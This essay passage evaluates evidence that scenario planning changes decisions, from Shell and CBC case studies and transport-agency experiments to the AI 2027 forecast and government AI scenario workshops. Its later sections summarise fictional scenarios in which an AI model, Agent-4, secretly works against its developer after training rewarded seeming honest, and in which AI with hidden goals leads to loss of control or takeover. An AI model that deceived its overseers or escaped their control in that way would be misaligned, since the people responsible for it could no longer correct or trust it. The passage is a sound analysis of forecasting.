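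The interviews support Hodgkinson and Wright on this point, because the managers were already avoiding the decision before the workshops started. Wright could also cite a project that used the same interview questions and succeeded. CBC Co, a Glasgow company that blended and bottled whisky, had no great worries at the start and mainly wanted to bottle 25 per cent more. After an invited outsider questioned their assumptions in the workshops, the managers came to see that customers who ordered at short notice were pushing their own risks onto CBC. The company held and paid for large stocks of bottles and labels, and it kept changing its production schedule. CBC had regarded this flexibility as its great strength, but it was costing the company money.

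The managers proposed that CBC run the supply chain for its whole parent group. Eighteen months later, the director of whisky operations said that this had happened and that the team had presented the scenario results to the group's board. This account includes a definite change and a route from the scenarios to the people who approved it, which is more than most of the Shell stories offer. The board's minutes would be better evidence than the director's recollection, because the same operational problems could have led CBC to ask for more control without the scenarios.

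Wright and colleagues attribute the difference between the companies to hope. CBC's managers thought a better solution existed, and Beta's did not. The researchers suggest that consultants could use the first interviews to tell whether a team is ready for scenarios. The idea is sensible, but it rests on two cases whose outcomes they already knew. At CBC they sorted 84 of 576 interview statements into the theory's categories. They admit this was "necessarily subjective", but they print all 84 so that readers can disagree. CBC also had an easier problem. It needed its parent company's consent to reorganise work it already understood, whereas Beta had to enter markets that were new to it.

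The suggestion also partly supports Whittington's view. If interviews can reveal that a team will not cope with scenarios, the consultants made a mistake by going ahead at Beta, although they could not have been expected to know it at the time.

In the other failure that Wright helped to document, the team never reached the stage of writing scenarios. The company, which O'Keefe and Wright call Alpha-a, made electronic units that control engines. In January 2005 it planned to raise more than $34 million to increase its capacity from about 20,000 units a year to 100,000. Most of the data in its prospectus came from one large customer, which then kept changing its forecast. The customer had expected to need 5,000 units a month, but by August 2005 it expected to need 2,700.

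That month the directors agreed to use scenarios to decide how far to expand. The consultants interviewed six of them in private. In October they circulated a 22-page report that grouped the directors' anonymous comments by subject. The report showed that the directors disagreed deeply about the company's future, and that all except the chief executive saw serious risks in the expansion. The project then stalled, key directors stopped taking part, and the chief executive still wanted to expand.

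Whittington's criticism seems stronger here than at Beta. In the report, the chief executive faced his colleagues' dissent before the team had done any work together. But the same step can go well. Arie de Geus's consultants at Shell fed managers' views back to them anonymously, and the teams liked it. The consultants also can't be blamed for the timing. The company had already decided to expand, and only the size of the expansion was still open.

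A good workshop can also fail after people return to work. *Strategy Workshops* quotes Johnson and colleagues' argument that the separation from daily work, which makes these events intense, "may hinder the transfer of ideas and plans" afterwards. Wack took his team to a monastery for that separation. It may have helped the planners think, but the refinery managers who had to act were not there.

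### Experiments on confidence and judgement

An experiment with a comparison group can show what a team would have done without scenarios, which a case study cannot. Researchers have mostly tested whether scenarios change how confident people are in their forecasts. Psychologists have long found that people are overconfident. A manager might say that next year's market share will almost certainly lie between 20 and 22 per cent, when 15 to 27 would be more realistic. If scenarios widen such ranges, they could lead managers to plan for more than one outcome.

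Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues searched the literature for *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014) and found only three experiments on managerial judgement, all with students. Two of them had conflicting results on confidence. In a 1993 study by Paul Schoemaker, MBA students gave wider ranges, indicating less confidence, after using scenarios on strategic issues of their own choice, such as profit margins. The study had no control group, so thinking about the question a second time might have had the same effect. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates for 50-year forecasts of things such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group that had read none. The students in the two studies also differed in how well they knew their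 subjects, which may help explain the conflicting results.

The third experiment dealt with framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. For example, a manager may accept a plan that "saves 200 of 600 jobs" but reject the same plan when it "loses 400 of 600 jobs". Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. The comparison with other tools is a strength because it helps separate the effect of scenarios from that of any structured exercise. But according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions.

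To test people who knew their field, Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops at US transport agencies, with guests who included company owners, transport executives and government planners. Each agency chose real investments, such as highways, rail lines and ports, that it was considering for the next 30 years. A few days before the workshop, the experts answered an online questionnaire about whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one scenario, keeping a similar mix of occupations in every group. In the morning, the experts discussed their scenario, voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it, and filled in the questionnaire again. In the afternoon, they heard the results from all the scenarios and filled in the questionnaire a last time.

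| Host | What the experts judged | Answers compared | Result after all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transport department | 16 investments | 343 | 55 per cent of answers changed, with no clear shift in overall confidence |
| Ocean port | 15 investments | 285 | 69 per cent changed, while average confidence went from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent |
| Federal transport agency | Strategies for 13 types of infrastructure | 351, from 27 experts | Support for the least flexible strategy fell from 65 to 50 per cent |

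Overall confidence barely changed at either of the first two hosts, which contradicts both earlier student experiments. The experts often changed their minds, but the increases and decreases in confidence roughly cancelled out.

The changes tended to match the scenario that each person had read. At the port, experts changed 62 judgements of investments that their group had found useful in its scenario, and 63 per cent of those changes favoured the investment, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgements. Investments that a group had found wasteful lost support in a similar way. People who had been completely certain at the start changed only about 36 per cent of their answers, compared with 71 per cent for the port's experts as a whole. Part of that gap exists because someone already certain in favour of a project cannot become more favourable.

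As Phadnis and colleagues say, these shifts are evidence that scenarios can influence experts, but they are also a little worrying. The experts were assigned scenarios at random, so reading one gave them no information about which future was more likely. Yet it changed their advice on a real 30-year plan. An agency that showed all its advisers the same scenario would probably have got advice tilted towards it. Anyone who presents a single scenario should expect this effect and should not assume that a change of mind is an improvement.

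The study has no control group either, because the agencies needed everybody's advice. People who answer the same questionnaire twice within a week change some of their answers anyway, so the study can't show how many of the changes the scenarios caused. The result on flexibility is also less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treated the 351 answers, 13 from each of 27 experts, as independent.

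A more recent experiment, Healey and Hodgkinson's *Overcoming strategic persistence* (2024), came closer to observing decisions. People played a business game over several rounds, during which a successful strategy stopped working and they had to change to succeed. Players who imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and, as a result, to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to persuade a successful company, and it fits Wack's description of Shell's "affair with expansion".

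Hodgkinson co-authored both this experiment and the Beta study, and their results are consistent. The game always contained a winning strategy, whereas Beta's managers had looked for one and found none. Scenarios may help people abandon a failing plan when a better one is available, but neither study shows that scenarios can create a better plan.

### Surveys and reviews

Surveys can cover many more companies than an experiment, but they give weaker evidence about causes. By 1981, 38 per cent of the Fortune 1000, the largest US companies, reported using scenarios. Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis in which companies that used scenarios grew faster and earned higher profits, but point out that successful companies may simply be more likely to do scenario planning.

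An invented example shows how large that effect could be. It has 100 profitable companies and 100 unprofitable ones, and scenarios do not change profits. Half of the profitable companies can afford a planning department that writes scenarios, but only a fifth of the unprofitable ones can. Seventy companies would then have scenarios, and 50 of those, or 71 per cent, would be profitable. Among the 130 without scenarios, only 38 per cent would be profitable. A consultant could truthfully report that companies using scenarios were almost twice as likely to make money. To learn more, researchers would have to follow companies from before they adopted the method, but companies rarely publicise how they plan.

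Reviewers of the literature mostly agree that it is thin. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls the literature's success stories "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint" and recommends studying failures. It includes the consultants among the factors to examine, which was Whittington's point. Derbyshire (2017), in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, cites a count of up to 23 techniques for building scenarios and at least ten ways to use them. A result for one combination may therefore be weak evidence about another. Derbyshire wants tests of which techniques work best.

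*Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) is the most systematic attempt to explain how scenario planning works. In a realist synthesis, researchers look for the reasoning through which an intervention has its effect and the conditions under which that reasoning occurs. The paper's example is a security camera in a car park. The camera cannot stop a thief by itself, but a thief may go elsewhere for fear of being caught, and a driver who notices the camera may remember to lock the car. Frith and Tapinos drafted a theory of this kind for scenario planning and refined it using published studies and their own experience of running workshops.

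They say they are asking how scenario planning works, not whether it does, and by "works" they mean that it changes how managers think. Their theory covers only managers who attend a workshop, not those who merely read the results, so it would exclude Edward Heath's ministers and most readers of published scenarios. Much of the literature they draw on consists of practitioners describing their own methods, so the synthesis can clarify the theory but cannot provide the missing evidence for it.

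Closer studies of single organisations also tend to look for changes in thinking. Burt and Nair (2020), in *Rigidities of imagination in scenario planning*, followed a large Scotch whisky maker for 24 months and concluded that its managers benefited mainly by letting go of old assumptions. *How managers' perceptions about dynamic complexity change* (2023) reports that senior managers from three large organisations revised mistaken views of a divisive problem after playing simulation games.

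Changes in thinking can also do harm. MacKay (2012) studied the top managers of a British engineering services company between 2010 and 2011, and asked whether relying too much on scenarios could make leaders so long-sighted that they neglect immediate problems. A study of one company can't settle the question, but satisfaction surveys would miss the problem, because managers may well enjoy discussing the distant future more than dealing with a late delivery.

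### Why the results flatter the method

Confidence, beliefs, satisfaction and profit are easier to measure than a changed decision, but none is a good substitute. Beta's managers believed the warning and did nothing. Of the experiments described here, only Healey and Hodgkinson's recorded whether people switched strategy, and no real business depended on their choices. The transport experts gave advice on real projects, but they were not accountable for it, and Phadnis and colleagues do not report which projects the agencies went on to fund. Wack's estimate that at most a third of Shell's decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios is much rougher than any of the experiments' figures, but he was estimating whether scenarios changed real decisions.

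Studying volunteers makes scenario planning look more effective than it is. An organisation that invites scenario planners in has usually accepted that its plans might be wrong, and managers who dislike the exercise can leave. Suppose 20 managers start a workshop and eight leave by lunchtime because they think it is a waste of time. If nine of the remaining twelve say it changed their thinking, the organisers can report a success rate of 75 per cent, although those nine are only 45 per cent of the managers who came. The managers who left probably include the sceptics whom the scenarios most needed to reach. At Alpha-a, a study that counted only the directors who stayed to the end would have missed the main result.

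Self-reports add to the problem because participants who have given up a day, or whose employer has paid a consultant, have a reason to say the exercise was worthwhile. People also find it hard to notice what changed their minds, and researchers usually ask them soon afterwards, before they have had to defend the new idea at a budget meeting. De Geus's planners at Shell found that what managers learn can fade within a few years.

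Retellings can exaggerate the findings. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, a magazine version of the transport study, opens with the delivery company UPS, where a scenario called "Brave New World" is said to have convinced managers to invest in retail shops. It then describes evidence beyond such anecdotes as "almost nonexistent". According to the magazine's online summary, participants' choices "often changed dramatically" and became more flexible. In the experiment itself, though, half of the answers still favoured the least flexible strategy.

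Some researchers would prefer to judge scenarios by what organisations do with them. Oliver (2023) proposes asking whether anyone implements the ideas that come out of a scenario project and whether those ideas influence policy or strategy. Millett (2013) drew on a long career as a consultant in *Four decades of business scenarios* and concluded that scenarios influenced corporate decisions when the team that wrote them stayed together to carry out its conclusions. That fits CBC, whose managers wrote the scenarios and then took their proposal to the board. But companies may keep a team together because they already intend to act.

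A fair test would need a company with many similar divisions. Head office could list every large investment each division was planning, then randomly choose half of the divisions to work through scenarios before the next budget. Two years later, someone who did not know which divisions had been chosen could read the minutes and count the projects each had cancelled, delayed or redesigned. With 15 divisions in each half, only a large effect would show up clearly, and head office would have to keep managers in the two halves from discussing the exercise with each other. But the trial would cost little beyond the workshops, and Shell, with its highly autonomous national companies, could have run one in 1973.

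## AI 2027 and the officials who read it

Shell's directors saw the company's oil scenarios years before the public did. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit research group, published *AI 2027* online in April 2025, and within seven weeks the US vice president said he had read it. The scenario is a month-by-month story in which an American company automates its own AI research and loses control of the resulting systems. Officials then must choose between slowing down and staying ahead of China.

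### Hundreds of predictions in one story

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had worked at OpenAI and left in 2024 after a public dispute. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he had written a shorter scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". He got many things wrong in it but correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on chip exports. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the new scenario was the sequel Kokotajlo had promised.

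His co-authors were Alexander; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and Eli Lifland, the top-ranked forecaster in a programme run by RAND, the think tank where Herman Kahn began. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), the team spent nearly a year refining hundreds of predictions before Alexander helped turn them into a narrative.

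For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. One trend was the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. That length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. At the faster rate, a system that could do one-hour tasks in March 2025 would do 64-hour tasks, or less than two working weeks of work, by March 2027. AI 2027 said that AI might by then do tasks that take a person years, which depends on the doubling continuing to speed up.

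The AI 2027 team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw that draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play roles and make decisions as a scenario unfolds, and more than a hundred people commented on drafts.

*AI 2027* resembles one of Kahn's scenarios, a chain of events leading forward from the present. But Kahn did not offer his scenarios as predictions, whereas *AI 2027* gave "predictive accuracy" as its goal. It is therefore a forecast told as a scenario, and readers could reasonably judge it by whether it came true.

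### OpenBrain and DeepCent

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each AI system to help build the next one, and AI 2027 measures the speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would have in three weeks without AI.

| Date in the story | What happens | Multiplier |
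|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain uses Agent-1 in its own research | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 turns every researcher into the manager of an AI team | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 writes code better than any human | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful to add | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 does AI research better than any human | 50 |

About half of AI progress comes from better algorithms, and the rest comes from more computing power, which AI does not speed up. A multiplier of 10 on algorithmic progress therefore makes overall progress about five times faster.

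In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027. By September a later model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company because its training rewarded it more for appearing honest than for being honest. OpenBrain's safety staff find signs of this and want to stop using the model. Others answer that the evidence is circumstantial and that the company's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower tells the press, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

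The story splits here into two endings. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarise them as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Humanity goes extinct if the committee races on. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains a weaker system that reasons in plain English, so that people can check what it is planning. The government then gives OpenBrain the computers of its American rivals, and a small group of executives and officials ends up controlling the most powerful technology in the world.

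*AI 2027* has only two endings, which share every event up to October 2027 and differ in what a committee decides. A reader who expected slower AI progress therefore had no scenario to plan with. In 1973, Shell's planners had written phantom scenarios for managers with similar doubts about timing, in which the oil shock came 5 or 15 years late. Kokotajlo and his colleagues instead described their uncertainty in notes beside the story. In one note, they wrote that events in 2027 could move up to five times slower or faster than shown. In *AI 2027 What Superintelligence Looks Like*, the AI Futures Project's note for the launch, Kokotajlo wrote that the team was "highly uncertain, of course".

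The AI Futures Project offered prizes for scenarios that rivalled *AI 2027* and later wrote one itself. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it. This scenario changes who is racing, but it still starts from the world of early 2026 and leads into 2027.

### What the vice president said

Within weeks of publishing AI 2027, the AI Futures Project reported almost a million visitors to its website, and its members had spoken at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Many visitors presumably stopped reading before the scenario reached October 2027.

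In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Six days later Douthat published an interview with Vice President JD Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), in which Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on while America stopped.

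Vance also told Douthat that the Catholic Church could offer moral leadership on AI but Washington could not, according to the Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026). A commentator in Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* thought Vance had praised AI in general terms while avoiding specific questions about its dangers.

Vance volunteered soon after publication that he had read AI 2027, and he had no stake in its authors' reputation. This is unusually good evidence that a scenario reached a powerful reader. P. W. Botha's reaction to Clem Sunter's briefing, by contrast, is known mainly from Sunter's own recollection.

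*AI 2027* also meets the test of a dated document more easily than anything Shell wrote. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) give the original publication date as 3 April and date the main corrections they later added to the website.

The evidence that AI 2027 changed a specific decision is much weaker. Vance expressed an opinion about a pause but did not commit the government to anything. Axios' *First look* (2026), published fifteen months after the scenario, credits it with reaching Vance and attracting attention among researchers and the media. Rodriguez and Cox, whose guest had good reason to mention any policy he had influenced, also credit it with readers. A claim of greater influence would need a directive, a bill or an agency paper that cites the scenario as a reason for a particular step.

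Even then, there would be other possible causes. In July 2026 Axios reported that the Trump administration had only just come around to the idea of AI safety. By then officials could see how fast AI was improving, and companies had begun to have serious incidents with their own systems. Vance's language had changed too, but in Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), he is uneasy mainly about people treating AI as a person. That has little to do with the AI 2027 scenario, in which OpenBrain loses control of Agent-4.

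The scenario changed what at least one senior official paid attention to. The evidence does not support saying that it changed a decision.

### Caution or a race?

Readers who wanted a slowdown disagreed about whether Vance's answer was good news. One critic argued online that the scenario had failed with the officials it most needed to persuade. The critic wrote that officials who have to choose between pausing and beating China will choose beating China every time, and that anyone who wanted to turn politicians against regulation would present exactly that choice. A defender replied that American officials had treated every new technology as a contest with China for about a decade, so it was remarkable that a vice president would discuss a pause at all.

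The defender is right that Vance did not get the idea of a rivalry between America and China from AI 2027, but the scenario gives that rivalry a great deal of weight. Chinese spies steal the crucial system, and fear of DeepCent is the best argument against stopping Agent-4. Even in the more hopeful ending, OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down and regains it only after the government gives it half of the world's AI computing power and American cyberattacks hold DeepCent back. Diplomats discuss a joint slowdown in December 2027, but the talks fail.

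The AI Futures Project did not intend AI 2027 as advice. In a footnote, it denied trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and said it hoped the events would not happen. Next to the second ending, it wrote that it preferred slowing down to racing, but that it did not endorse many of the choices in either branch and would make recommendations later.

Some critics suspected that the authors still shared the outlook of the companies they were warning about. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* points out that leaving OpenAI over safety proves only that Kokotajlo disagreed with it on at least one serious matter. He could still share most of its assumptions. Shared assumptions may explain why an arms race seemed natural to him, but they are not evidence that the race he described was unrealistic.

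Postponing the recommendations probably mattered more. An official who finished the story in 2025 knew of a terrible danger and had a strong reason not to act on it alone. The managers in Hodgkinson and Wright's failed project were in a similar position and avoided the decision.

The recommendations came in July 2026, in the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, America and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, until 2040. Each government regulates its own companies and can check on the other's. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that about 99 per cent of the computing power used for AI is in data centres large enough to declare and inspect, and that the equipment for this would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. He also thought America could start by itself, because Chinese companies largely build on American progress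 and would slow down too.

That directly answers the question Vance raised fourteen months earlier. An official may doubt the figures, and even the authors gave such a deal only a 5 to 20 per cent chance. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still worth recommending "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

### The year in the title

AI 2027 used its authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely for superhuman AI to arrive. Their median, the date by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, was later. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI an 8 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 47 per cent after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is in 2029, and there is a 72 per cent chance that superhuman AI arrives after 2027.

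At publication, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030. The term means an AI that does any programming task as well as the best engineer, faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo expected one sooner, but in May 2025 he was already telling Douthat that 2028 was more likely than 2027. Readers who saw only the title would not have known either forecast.

The team knew the title "AI 2027" was a risk. Kokotajlo later disclosed that he had ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first among the options and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third, and that in hindsight only the third would have been an improvement. A researcher the team had consulted early on complained that the title sacrificed credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025. Others thought no alternative would have drawn as many readers. Nobody can test how another title would have done, but a date does give people something definite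 to argue about.

It also gave them something to mark. The project's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026:

| When | Whose forecast | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder by 2030 (median) |
| May 2025 | Kokotajlo | The scenario's events in 2028 rather than 2027 |
| July 2025 | The team | Median for a superhuman coder moved back by 1.5 years |
| End of 2025 | Kokotajlo | AI that companies would keep over all their programmers by late 2029 (median) |
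| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | The same milestone by mid-2028 (median) |
| July 2026 | Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 (median) |
| November 2026 | All six authors of the update | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, likely in 2027 |

Part of the movement comes from differences between the milestones. The fifth row is from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

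The postponement drew public complaints in November 2025 from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that current methods will produce human-level AI, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI. Krishnan objected that authors who no longer believed the date in their title should change more than a footnote. On 22 November the AI Futures Project added a note to the top of the website, explaining that nobody knew exactly when such AI would arrive, that 2027 had been the most likely year at publication, and that the median forecasts had been somewhat later.

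The reply was accurate, since the longer medians were on record. Krishnan still had a point, because AI 2027 put the year in its title and the qualification where few readers would look. He advised an administration that wanted fast AI development, and the slipped date also gave him a respectable reason to dismiss the warning without discussing whether companies could control their systems.

A delay of a year or two in the arrival of dangerous AI systems should have mattered less to policy than it did to the argument. Suppose inspectors need two years to build and test equipment for verifying an agreement with China. If dangerous systems arrive in April 2027, work has to start in April 2025. If they arrive in 2029, a government that started in 2025 has the equipment two years early, which costs a little money. Shell's phantom scenarios let managers make this kind of comparison, and a second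 version of *AI 2027* set three or five years later could have let officials do the same.

### How accurate was it?

Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* argues that the team presented speculative fiction as rigorous analysis. A writer known as Titotal examined the mathematics of the model behind the dates in detail and found mistakes. The team paid Titotal $500, agreed to fix most of the mistakes, and kept its conclusion that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz thanked Titotal but added that most other forecasts would fail sooner under such scrutiny. That is a fair defence of the effort that went into the model, but it does not make the dates more reliable.

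The predictions for 2025 are a better check because they can now be graded. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. At 65 per cent, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July 2026 more data had raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and the result depended on how they combined the predictions. Averaging them one by one had already given 75 per cent in February, but they published the lower figure as their headline. No planner at Shell left a comparable record of how the 1972 scenarios had fared.

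In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in August that their forecasts had shortened only slightly. In November, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, which makes Claude, was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of reaching that speed by November 2026. All six authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially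 slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

They reached this view using several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives a date in 2027, and extending the speed-up that staff at AI companies report gives mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027 or somewhat later, depending on how much they assume AI was already speeding up research in May 2026. The methods are not fully independent, because most of them rely on recent data from Anthropic or on METR's estimate. That estimate is also uncertain, as METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The authors published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these unlikely to change the main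 conclusion.

Other forecasters have also changed their estimates. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and has called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many sceptics remain, but the November 2025 argument that the authors had quietly given up on their date no longer describes what the authors believe.

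### One story or several

AI 2027 lost credibility by telling a single story with dates. For about a year, critics could point to forecasts that kept moving away from 2027, while the administration's advisers were deciding how seriously to take the risk. An official who dismissed the scenario then may not have returned to it in November 2026.

A set of scenarios with different dates would have been harder to dismiss, but also harder to check against events. Wack gave his scenarios no probabilities, and planners have been able to claim success for them ever since. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote down what they expected month by month, so readers can see that progress in 2025 ran at two-thirds of the predicted speed and that research in late 2026 was moving faster than in the scenario. They could also have published a slower scenario, with a probability for each, and still made predictions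 that readers could check.

If AI that can replace the best researchers arrives in 2027, people will probably remember the title *AI 2027* as a bold prediction that came true. Its authors had thought a later date more likely than not, and spent much of 2025 explaining this. Officials who take precautions in 2027 may also say that *AI 2027* persuaded them. Anyone checking that claim should look for what those officials wrote and approved before METR published its estimate.

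## AI scenario exercises in governments and companies

The officials who read *AI 2027* did not help write it. In other projects, people who might have to act on an AI scenario have helped write or discuss one. Some AI companies have also committed in writing to take certain steps if a particular scenario occurs.

### A workshop in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people met in Ottawa to discuss what advanced AI could mean for national security. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies.

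Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the scenarios in *AI National Security Scenarios* from three uncertainties: how fast AI would improve, whether people could control it, and how many developers would be at the frontier. All the scenarios were set in 2030. Participants read a background paper and then discussed the scenarios in groups.

| Scenario | What worried the group | What it recommended |
|---|---|---|
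| AI hardly improves, but its use spreads | Infrastructure that depends on a few AI systems | More information sharing between security services and companies |
| AI comes close to human ability | People forgetting how to do work that AI has taken over | Licences for AI developers, and incident reports like those in aviation |
| Several companies each control a superintelligence | Commercial pressure to neglect oversight | Agreements in advance on when a state may take over a company |
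| Two rival states each control one | A state attacking first because it misjudges its rival | Careful export controls, and ways for rivals to exchange information |
| One American company controls the only one | A nuclear strike by a rival that fears falling behind | Emergency plans now, and archives that are not digital |

Participants also discussed a superintelligence under Chinese control and saw no benefits in it. They were less afraid of an American one because the United States was Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if that changed, some suggested hoping "to be on their good side". The exchange revealed an assumption in Canadian thinking that the alliance would last, but nobody appears to have made a plan in response.

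Cass-Beggs and da Mota sorted policies into "no regrets" measures, which would help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which would matter in only one. They judged the cost of acting now to be "relatively modest", which is hard to accept for a list that includes resource stockpiles, citizen defence brigades and the ability to stop anyone in the world from creating superintelligence. They also chose the measures without considering political feasibility, which left the hardest part to the officials.

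Little has been published about what followed the workshop. In February 2026 Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight unit, whose staff had led two of the groups, published four AI scenarios of its own in *Foresight on AI* (2026). In June the government published a national AI strategy. According to RAS-NSA (2026), a Canadian network of security researchers, the strategy covered the economic benefits of AI at length but did not address security or military questions. The network then asked four experts what the government should consider, and the English edition of its publication cites the Ottawa workshop as a reason to prepare. But da Mota was one of the four experts, so the citation may not be independent.

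The Privy Council Office was also worried before the workshop. Its intelligence analysts had written of "unexpected and unintended leaps in capability" in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023). The workshop passes the test of a dated document, since its background paper came first, but no decision can be traced to it. The strategy's silence is evidence that the workshop did not change Canada's public policy. Outsiders cannot know whether it changed anything inside the security agencies, whose plans are secret.

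### Tabletop exercises

The Ottawa participants discussed each future but did not have to act in it. Tabletop exercises make players act, which can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to take charge.

In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held a four-hour exercise in which more than 50 specialists from government and industry responded to a simulated security incident involving an AI system. In January 2025 the agency published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents. The playbook is a more definite result than anything traceable to the Ottawa workshop. But the agency was already planning it when it held the exercise, so the participants probably improved a document that would have existed anyway. They were also practising for a cyberattack, not for an AI system that had escaped human control.

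The *AI 2027* team's exercises are evidence of what players thought plausible, not of what those players did when they went back to work.

### The UK government's AI 2030 scenarios

The UK's Government Office for Science wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. It picked five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how widely people would use it, and gave each one two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The office removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The office's report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024, but the public first saw it in April 2025.

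The Government Office for Science rewrote its AI scenarios with two other government bodies in June 2026. In the new set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), AI progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", continues in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", and accelerates sharply in "Take-Off". In Take-Off, AI systems have hidden goals and control critical systems.

The office gave the scenarios no probabilities and deliberately left out anything the UK government might do. Departments are meant to add their own policies and see how those policies perform in each scenario. For example, officials planning a retraining scheme could ask whether it would be worth the money in Slow Burn, where few people lose their jobs, and whether it would be big enough in Transformation Economy, where AI displaces a large share of office workers by 2030.

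Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, writes in the foreword that departments have used the first set to test their policies. She does not name a department or a policy, and her office has an interest in the scenarios' success. Departments can also choose whether to use the scenarios, whereas Shell's directors in 1972 told the large operating companies to test their strategies. The UK scenarios meet the criterion of a dated document, but not those of a named decision and independent evidence. The missing evidence would be easy to provide, because a department that tested a policy should have a paper recording what it changed. Until such a paper is public, nobody outside government can know whether the scenarios changed any decision.

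The dates may also be wrong. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work from 2029. Under the *AI 2027* team's latest forecasts, that could happen before 2028. If it does, a department that prepared for Take-Off will have anticipated the event but got its date wrong, as Shell's planners did in January 1973.

### From scenarios to capabilities

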